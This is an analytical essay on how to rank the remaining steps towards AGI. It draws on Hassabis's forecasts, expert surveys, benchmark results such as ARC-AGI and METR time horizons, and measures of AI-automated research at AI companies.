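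His list changed much less than his date. Memory, long-term planning and consistency were on it in January 2025 and still there in 2026. "Reasoning" became "long-term reasoning", probably because of progress by the reasoning models released in between. Continual learning moved to the front. No major item disappeared between January and April 2026, though the date came closer by at least a year. When Tom's Guide reported the October date, it still took its list of missing abilities from the April interview, so there is no sign that he had removed anything by then.

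His opinion of the list did change. In January 2026 he leaned towards thinking one or two breakthroughs were needed, and by April he was evenly divided. In May he told Axios that his shorter forecast reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

That shift seems too small to explain the new date. If AGI would take three years with no idea missing and ten years with one missing, lowering the chance of a missing idea from 65% to 50% would cut the average wait only from 7.6 years to 6.5. The middle of Hassabis's range fell much further, from 7.5 years in January to 2.5 in October. He must also have come to expect faster work on the steps themselves, or have settled for an easier goal.

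Hassabis's definition of AGI may have changed slightly. In January he wanted a system that could produce a theory like general relativity or found a new style of art, and that also had physical skill, on which he thought robots were "still way off". The October profile describes AGI as the full cognitive range of the human brain and doesn't mention the body. Leaving out robotics would bring the date closer without any technical progress. Gary Marcus compared the January and May forecasts in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026). Marcus shares the January definition, agrees with Hassabis's reasons for thinking that current systems fall far short of it, and expects no AGI this decade.

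### Whether such lists fit such dates

A list of unsolved research problems fits poorly with a predicted date two or three years away. Some of the problems are old. Long-term planning is still on the list, although researchers were already publishing work in the early 1990s on hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program plans at several levels at once. Hassabis isn't sure the list is complete, since he allows an even chance that a big idea is missing.

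One way to test a date like this is to forecast each step separately. Suppose each of the four steps from April has an 80% chance of being finished by the end of 2029. If they are independent, the chance of finishing all four is 41%. For AGI by then to be more likely than not, each step needs a chance of just over 84%, and for a 90% chance of AGI, each needs about 97%. I suspect many people who find 2029 reasonable as a single date would hesitate to give continual learning a 97% chance of being finished by then.

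The same check works for Hassabis's own odds. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in April he called AGI within five years very likely. If "very likely" means 80%, and existing methods are certain to succeed in the half of cases where no idea is missing, those cases contribute 50 percentage points. The other 30 must come from the half where an idea is missing, so researchers would need a 60% chance of finding it and putting it to use within five years. If two independent ideas are missing, each would need a chance of about 77%. Those chances are high for ideas nobody has yet described, though they aren't absurd with so many people looking.

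Hassabis has two good answers. First, the steps are probably not independent, because a system with better memory should also be better at long plans. If one advance solved both memory and continual learning, and each remaining step still had an 80% chance, the chance of completing them all would rise from 41% to 51%. Second, a problem's age is a poor guide to its difficulty when researchers have only recently had enough computing power to attack it, as happened with computer vision. He also told Axios in May that coding agents were making engineers much more productive.

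The date is possible given these answers, but they give little reason to think that a particular step is nearly done. His public reasons, better agents and confidence in the technical path, apply to AI in general. Someone working on continual learning might have seen results that justify 97%, but outsiders would need to see them too.

### Asking many researchers about many milestones

Surveys make it possible to compare one ranking with many others, and older surveys can be checked against what happened. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports the most useful one, conducted in 2016 by academics and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They asked about human-level AI and about when AI would be able to do each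 of 32 narrower tasks. Some respondents gave the year by which a task had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being possible, while others gave the chance that it would be possible in 10, 20 or 50 years. Each person answered for only a few tasks, so the median for each task comes from a few dozen answers.

Several of the dates were badly wrong, some too early and others too late. The median forecast was about 2019 for playing new levels of the video game Angry Birds better than the best people, and about 2022 for folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee. Neither had happened by those dates. The median for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students, was about 2050. But in November 2025 the AI company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored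 90. The median for routinely proving theorems that top journals would publish was about 2060. According to Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*, OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. If that claim stands, at least the difficulty of the theorems is no longer the obstacle.

Researchers also got the order wrong. They expected robots to match people at folding laundry 28 years before AI matched the best students at the Putnam, but AI reached the Putnam milestone first. Their ordering was more accurate within one kind of work. As they expected, AI wrote a good school essay before it wrote a bestselling novel, but almost anyone could have guessed that. It is much harder to rank tasks from different kinds of work, such as writing an essay and folding a shirt, and lists of steps towards AGI contain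 many such comparisons.

Patrick Levermore scored the survey in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). By his count, the median forecasts implied that nine tasks would be possible by early 2023, and ten were. He also calculated the researchers' Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. They scored 0.21, which Levermore considers fairly good.

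But imagine a forecaster who knew only that about nine of the 32 tasks would be done and had no idea which. Giving every task the same 28% chance would have scored 0.22. The researchers' knowledge of which tasks were easier therefore earned them almost nothing. They had a good sense of the general pace and, at least over those first six or seven years, very little of the order. (Levermore had to judge for himself whether AI had achieved some of the tasks, and a few different verdicts would change both scores.)

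A later edition shows how much forecasts depend on the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, let alone 69 years later. A person's list of missing steps could well depend as much on how the interviewer asks for it.

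### Asking about the past, and about scaling

Robin Hanson tried to avoid forecasts by asking about past progress. From 2012 he asked AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years, and whether progress was speeding up. The typical answer was 5–10%, with hardly any acceleration. At that pace the subfields would need 200 to 400 years to cover the whole distance. The question has an advantage over forecasts because researchers know their own subfield's past better than they can predict progress in other subfields. The answers would also provide a ranking, because the subfields with the smallest percentages would have the furthest to go.

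Hanson's sample was small, though, and consisted of whoever he happened to meet. His extrapolation also assumed that each subfield would keep progressing at its own steady rate, but large language models then improved translation, question answering and programming together within a few years. The percentage a specialist gave for one of these subjects could have been accurate for the previous twenty years and still a terrible guide to the next ten.

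The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked in a survey whether current methods could lead to AGI. Its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* reports that 76% of 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. About two thirds of the respondents worked at universities, which can't afford the largest training runs. They chose to take part, so they may not represent the field.

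It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that what he meant by scaling included innovation. A respondent who took current approaches to mean only larger pretraining runs could agree with the majority and still share Amodei's expectations, because much of the recent progress has come from post-training. The AAAI result is evidence that most of these researchers think something is missing, but it doesn't show what that is or how long it would take to find.

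More recent forecasts are no closer to the companies' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier questions. If half of the experts' 80% chance falls before 2050, their overall chance of AGI by that year is only about 40%.

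The definition is demanding: AGI must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. That explains some of the gap between 2050 and Hassabis's 2028 or 2029, but probably not twenty years of it, because his definition is demanding too. The institute also concluded in 2026, from recent results on tests of AI, that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Researchers who underestimate progress on tests may still be right that a particular step will hold everything up, but their record gives little reason to trust their judgement about which step it will be.

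### Who gains from which ranking

Each of these people has something to gain from his answer. A company that needs investors benefits if the remaining steps mainly require money. A founder with a different method benefits if the leading companies lack what his method provides, and three of the five people in the first table are such founders. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with Javed to build agents that learn continually, LeCun founded a company to build models of the physical world, and Sutskever's company pursues its own research direction. Marcus has written for years that the present approach will fall short, so an early AGI would be awkward for him.

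It is harder to tell how Hassabis's interests affect his views. Admitting that breakthroughs may be needed seems to go against his interests, but he told Kantrowitz that Google DeepMind's large research staff gives it an advantage in looking for them. Forecasting that advanced AI will arrive soon also helps him in several ways. He leads Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to 澎湃新闻. In August, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), he handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind, and he is now Alphabet's chief scientist. He also told Axios in May that he had used some deliberately provocative phrases, such as "foothills of the singularity", to get governments and economists to prepare. He may still believe his forecast.

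People may also acquire a financial stake in an idea because they already believe it. Sutton moved to the University of Alberta in 2003 and kept working on reinforcement learning when it was out of fashion and he had no company to promote. He therefore believed that learning from experience is central to intelligence long before he had a financial stake in the idea. That is a reason to think he is sincere, but people who have spent decades on one problem can easily overrate its importance.

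Expertise also has both benefits and limits. The heads of AI companies see results months before anyone else, but they mostly see progress with their own methods. Specialists in continual learning know better than anyone why earlier attempts failed, but they may have no idea what a training run a hundred times larger would do. I would trust either group more to judge whether an experiment is promising than to judge how hard its own step is compared with the others.

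Outsiders can check a ranking more easily if its author says beforehand what would count as finishing each step. Hassabis has done this for creativity. He proposes training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The goal is clear, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so the system might fail because it had too little training data, even if it were capable of creativity.

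His other example is whether AI could invent a game as good as Go. He told Y Combinator that today's systems clearly can't and that something is probably missing. But he also said it was possible that nothing is missing and that a sufficiently creative person could already do it with the same tools.

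## What test results show about the order in which problems fall

Test scores provide a way to rank the remaining steps without relying on anyone's opinion of their own field. The obvious criterion is that the hardest step is the one where AI systems score lowest. Another is that it's the one where their scores rise most slowly, which can give the opposite answer.

Suppose AI systems score 20% on a test of planning, up from 0% a year ago, and 60% on a test of factual accuracy, up from 55%. Planning has the lower score, but at these rates it would reach 100% in four years, while accuracy would take eight.

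Both criteria work badly for scores near zero. Suppose a system has to get all five parts of a task right. If it gets each part right 30% of the time, it completes the task in 0.2% of attempts. At 50% per part it completes 3%, at 80% it completes 33%, and at 95% it completes 77%. A system that improved steadily at every part would seem to make no progress for a long time and then improve rapidly. A score of zero therefore shows that a step is unfinished, but gives little indication of how far away it is.

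### Ten abilities in two models

The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 show how much the choice of criterion matters. Each ability is worth ten points, so one that already has eight can rise by only two. I have therefore added the share of GPT-4's missing points that GPT-5 gained.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
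| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 100% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 70% |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 50% |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 40% |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 25% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In 2023, GPT-4 scored zero on reasoning, storing memories, vision and hearing. Reasoning then gained more points than any other ability, though a ranking by lowest score would have placed it level with storing memories. The zeros for vision and hearing showed only that the version of GPT-4 tested couldn't take in images or sound.

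Storing long-term memories comes last by both criteria, so it is the best candidate for the hardest step in this table. The tests are everyday requests, such as summarising the end of a draft novel the model read yesterday or formatting a balance sheet by a rule somebody explained earlier in the week.

Speed and memory retrieval also gained nothing, but for different reasons. The retrieval score stayed flat partly because both models got no marks for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. One test question is about Napoleon's main strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. GPT-5 reads, writes and calculates quickly, but it is slow with images and sound, and often slow when it reasons before answering. Developers accepted some of that delay in return for better answers. A score can therefore stay flat because developers gave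 up one ability to improve another, and I doubt anyone would call speed the hardest step towards AGI.

How a test divides abilities also affects which ones appear to improve slowly. GPT-5 can handle much longer documents than GPT-4, which seems like an improvement in working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues count most of that improvement under reading and writing, so working memory appears to have improved more slowly than it did.

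They also acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. If storing memories counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 44%. If the weakest ability set the total, as a literal reading of their engine comparison implies, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero. That can't be right, because GPT-5 is plainly more useful.

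### Comparing systems with people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a March 2026 framework by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a different scale: the percentage of people an AI system beats in each of the ten faculties. Evaluators would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The paper illustrates this only with invented systems, so it doesn't yet rank any real weaknesses.

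Switching from raw scores to percentiles among adults could reorder a ranking by itself. Suppose a system answers 94% of questions about counting objects correctly but solves only 40% of a set of logic puzzles. Its weak point is logic if we compare raw scores. But if nearly every adult gets 99% of the counting questions right and the typical adult solves 25% of the puzzles, its weak point is counting when we compare percentiles.

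For the same reason, percentages from different tests don't show which step is harder. Anyone who writes a test can lower the scores by choosing harder questions. Human scores on the same tests provide a common reference point, but only for abilities that people have.

The framework separates learning from memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues combine. A system that recalls old facts but can't update them has a learning problem, while one that takes in a new fact and loses it a week later has a memory problem. GPT-5's score of zero doesn't distinguish between the two, which would probably need different fixes.

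A common objection to both profiles is that human categories may miss what matters in a machine. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* largely accepts this. It says that some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for AI, and that machines already have abilities people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings with laser pulses. It also says researchers still need to show how each faculty affects performance in real work.

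A more serious problem with ranking steps by their scores is that a step nobody can test will never have the lowest score, however hard it is. The paper reports large gaps in the available tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Most of the experts whose lists the previous section compared also named learning as a missing ability.

### Tests built to expose a missing ability

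Some researchers look for tasks that people find easy and AI systems can't do. The best-known examples are the ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet devised and the ARC Prize Foundation runs. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, and just as efficiently, so its tests use puzzles the system hasn't seen.

In ARC-AGI-2, the system sees a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, and has to work out the rule. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning score in ARC Prize's contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Commercial models, which don't have to run within the contest's limits, reached a similar level earlier. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 90.4% for that model in July.

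ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, uses simple games without instructions. The player has to explore, learn how the game works, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games before launch, and people can solve all of them. The best AI model at launch scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

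We would expect a rise this sudden from the five-part example. An attempt can fail because of poor exploration, a wrong idea of the rules, a wrong goal or a bad plan, and models may have been improving at all four well before the combined score rose. In March, someone judging by the lowest score would have chosen this as one of the hardest steps left, and it lasted about six months.

The foundation also wrongly expected AI systems to keep needing far more moves than people, even in games they could solve. The test's scoring rewards players who use few moves. With its best setup, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now observes that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do, so the difficulty was in understanding the game.

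Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose almost as fast. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI, a research institute, launched the set in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected the problems after finding errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath collection. Errors in a test can cause correct answers to be marked wrong, so a score may stop rising because of flaws in the test rather than the limits of the model.

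Scores on longer practical tasks were lower. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests software development and similar work, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. The lower score doesn't show that programming is harder than research mathematics, for the reason given above about comparing percentages. Scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 were also rising quickly, as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 37.3%.

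The same step can look nearly finished or little more than half done, depending on how the test is scored. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test that uses questions about real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of them correctly in all five attempts. If every question were equally hard for the model and its attempts were independent, it would answer about 91% correctly on a single attempt. If it always succeeded on some questions and always failed on the rest, its single-attempt score would also be 62.5%.

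### What a change of settings did for memory

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and its task. This harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

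OpenAI had already examined this effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness used at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move. Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with summaries. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. (OpenAI ran this comparison itself.)

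Much of Astra's gain may have come from the handling of the game's history rather than from preserved reasoning. With its reasoning setting off, Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet it scored 35.2% on the standard harness and 96.7% on the other one.

Remembering what happened during a single game therefore looks like an engineering problem, since the 37-point gain required no new idea and no change to the model's weights. But better storage helps only if the model can work out something worth storing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness with tools for memory and running code that scored just 5.2% on the public games in May 2026. Sol still fell far short of Astra, even with its reasoning preserved and its history summarised.

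Neither setting changes the model or gives it lasting memory, so what it works out in one game doesn't make it better at the next. The balance sheet request from Hendrycks and colleagues needs that kind of memory, because it depends on something the model learned days earlier, perhaps in another conversation.

Repeated summaries could cover days or weeks if each lost very little. If each one kept 95% of the useful details, about 60% would remain after ten summaries and 8% after fifty. A good summary would do better by keeping the most important details. But a model writing the summaries, like someone new to a job, often couldn't tell which details would matter six months later. Anyone who thinks a model can choose well enough can treat lasting memory as an engineering problem too. The ARC-AGI-3 games end too soon to test this.

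The choice of harness also affects how fast progress seems to be. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large increase.

Some harnesses contain part of the reasoning needed to solve the games. In April 2026 the foundation built one with as much human understanding of the games as possible, and it scored 95.3% on the public set. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet's rule is to exclude harnesses made for the test and allow general settings that every customer can use. By that rule Astra's higher score is legitimate. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also favours testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, but warns that a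 web search can turn a test of memory into a test of searching.

### Time horizons

Most tests measure how many questions an AI system gets right. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI agent. The agent tends to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results, and the agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts success in half of attempts. A four-hour horizon means four hours of work for a skilled person, though the agent might finish the same work in ten minutes.

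METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Unlike a percentage, a horizon has no maximum, so in principle it can keep rising as systems improve.

Horizons at 80% success are much shorter. In a simple model where the agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of human work, its chance of success on a task of length t is

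0.5^(t / h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives a task about 0.32 times as long as h. An agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have one of about five hours at 80%, and about 14 minutes at 99%. The gap may be wider in practice. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The month before, METR had put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. These figures may not describe the same systems, and "reliably" has no fixed percentage, but they differ by a factor of ten.

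The measurements have since reached the limit of METR's tasks. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find where an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the agent often fails. When only a few tasks are long enough for that, one extra success or failure can change the estimate a great deal.

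Adding longer tasks takes a lot of labor because people have to do them first. Fifty tasks of 160 hours each, with three people timed on every one, would take 24,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work for one person. The tasks would also need clear, scorable results, which are harder to arrange for a month of work than for an afternoon's.

Measuring longer horizons could help settle the argument over lasting memory. If long inputs fail as a substitute after days or weeks, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, and nobody solves lasting memory first, growth in horizons should slow at about that length. If horizons passed a month of human work without slowing, lasting memory would look much less like a separate step, at least for this kind of task. A measurement that stops at 16 hours can't show either result.

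### When a test falls

A high score can mean that developers have completed the step a test was meant to measure, or that the test measured it poorly. Critics can always choose the second explanation once they have seen the score, so it helps to ask what evidence would count against it.

Developers may have trained their models for the test. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic hasn't explained the jump on ARC-AGI-3, and specially prepared data and reinforcement learning are plausible causes. People gain real skills through practice too, so such training is a problem only if the skill doesn't carry over to other tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend checking for this by rewording the questions or using similar new ones.

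A program can also score points on a test using methods much narrower than the ability the test is named after. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program without a neural network that searches for short rules to explain each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. It scores 13.33% on the public puzzles and costs a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. They compare this score to those of the leading 2025 contest entries on the private puzzles. So the first 13 points needed little that anyone would call general intelligence, though this doesn't show that such a program could reach 90%.

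In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, which are both sets of grid puzzles, but only 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, which is made up of games. The gap suggests that its high scores on the puzzles did not show a general ability to handle new problems. Part of the gap may have come from the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims nearly full marks for the same model with the company's own software, but this result needs independent checking.

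I think Astra probably made real progress on the games, but in something narrower than "learning new skills". It solved games outside the public set, using general-purpose settings and fewer moves than most people needed. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress, but stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Researchers had a similar argument over the Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles that were supposed to require common sense.

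Even a good test changes the order in which problems are solved. It supplies the quick feedback that Narayanan thinks matters most, and a well-known test also gives developers a reason to act on that feedback. Low public scores attract the most work, while an ability without a good test may get little attention.

Research judgement is now going through this process. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) describes TasteVal, a test that compares AI models with 24 human experts on eight tasks from AI development. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. The test covers designing experiments and interpreting results, but not choosing which problem to work on. That choice is much harder to score because it can take years to learn whether a problem was worth the effort.

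## What slows research when AI does part of it

No test yet measures how well AI can choose a research problem, but AI companies can learn something about this from their own work because they now hand much of their research to AI. If AI does a project's programming in an hour and the project still takes two months, something other than programming is slowing it down. The hardest remaining step, by this criterion, is the one that holds up the rest of the work after AI has sped up the other steps. This also matters for Altman's premise that existing tools will help people find the missing insights, because faster tools help little if something else is holding up the search.

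### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up 80 days of the work but not the other 20. If AI does its part 50 times faster, that part takes 1.6 days and the whole project takes 21.6, which is about 4.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project can never run more than five times faster.

In general, if AI makes a share p of the original work s times faster, then

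overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its AI model Claude to develop new models, applies the same reasoning to organisations.

In the example, the 20 days that AI can't speed up now make up 93% of the project. Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than a day and a half, while halving those 20 days would save ten. The work in those days is no harder than it was before, and it may not be difficult at all, since the time could be spent waiting for a signature.

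The law applies only if people keep working in the same way, and they may not. Suppose a researcher spends two days choosing an idea and eight days testing it, and one in five of her ideas works. If she skipped the thinking, only one in twenty would work. A success therefore takes her 50 days on average if she thinks first and 160 days if she doesn't. Now suppose AI makes the tests 50 times faster. A success takes about 11 days if she still thinks first, but only about three if she tests every idea she has. That is nearly 16 times faster than her original 50 days, which exceeds the law's limit of five because she has replaced her judgement with fast tests. But she also runs four times as many tests per success, so this works only if each test needs little computing power and has a result that is easy to read.

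### What the companies measure

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This figure counts lines that reach production, and Anthropic says its leaders' public estimate of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* questioned an earlier version of the 90% claim, in examining a forecast Amodei made in March 2025.

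The share of code that AI writes can be much larger than the share of work it saves. If programming takes up 30% of an engineer's week and Claude writes 80% of the code without taking up anyone's time, the engineer saves 24% of the week and becomes about 1.3 times as fast. Putting the 80% straight into Amdahl's formula would instead give a speedup of up to five times. The gain is smaller than 1.3 times if Claude writes the easier lines or if somebody has to check them.

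The typical Anthropic engineer also added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't bring the next model four years closer, because nobody had planned to spend those years on them.

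Asking staff how much AI speeds up their work also has problems. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced about four times as much with the latest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. But METR also objected that the report did not consider the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

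Anthropic's newest measure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". This was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The rating scale, developed by Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude leads a task at AL4, meaning it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, it may do large parts of the task, but under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

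凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so Anthropic used its own product to rate that product. The cut-off at AL4 may also exaggerate how sudden the change was, because a task just short of AL4 in February added nothing to the figure but could count in full after a small improvement.

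The index doesn't measure speed. If the 26% took no time at all and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times faster. If Claude instead made the 26% ten times faster, doubled the speed of another 64% at AL3, and left the last 10% as it was, research would be about 2.2 times faster, and more than half of the time saved would come from work that Claude didn't lead. A growing share of AI work also doesn't show that each improvement is making the next one easier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws this distinction.

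OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under a person's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) notes that the company set the goal, wrote the definition and graded the result. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how long the agents run, not how much they get done (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*), so an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach still adds to the total.

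Experiments per researcher also reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers often run several agents at once, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports, but people still set the priorities and assess the results. How many agents one person can supervise depends on how much help each agent needs. If each six-hour task needs ten minutes of help, one researcher could supervise 36 agents, provided they don't all get stuck at once, but only six if each task needs an hour.

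OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can check very little of this, since evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls these releases patchy.

### Choosing what to work on

Claude is at its best when somebody else has set the goal. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, it has to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. (The result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against expecting anything similar in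 real training runs.)

Claude is much weaker at choosing goals. To see whether it was improving at the smaller decisions within a project, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, compared the model's choice with the researcher's. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

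Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had made a mistake, which favours the model. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same mistakes. It shows some improvement in judgement, but not that Claude could run a project unsupervised.

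Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even if it never learned to choose good problems. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most of the work in between is scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what could follow human-level AI, likewise attributes most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes.

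This argument is good for any step that needs only more work on known methods, but weaker if a step such as lasting memory needs a new idea. Suppose that four years of incremental work remain, followed by a two-year search for an idea that AI can't speed up. If AI makes the incremental work ten times faster, the total falls from six years to 2.4, and the search takes up two of those years.

### Waiting for experiments

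Tests that need little computing power can replace judgement, as they did for the imaginary researcher, but some of the most important tests in AI need a great deal. A new network design that works well in a small model may not work in a large one, and finding out can take a large training run. No laboratory has enough computing power to try twenty designs this way, so somebody has to choose well which ones to test. Judgement and computing power are therefore linked bottlenecks, because a laboratory with less computing power for experiments depends more on judgement to make progress.

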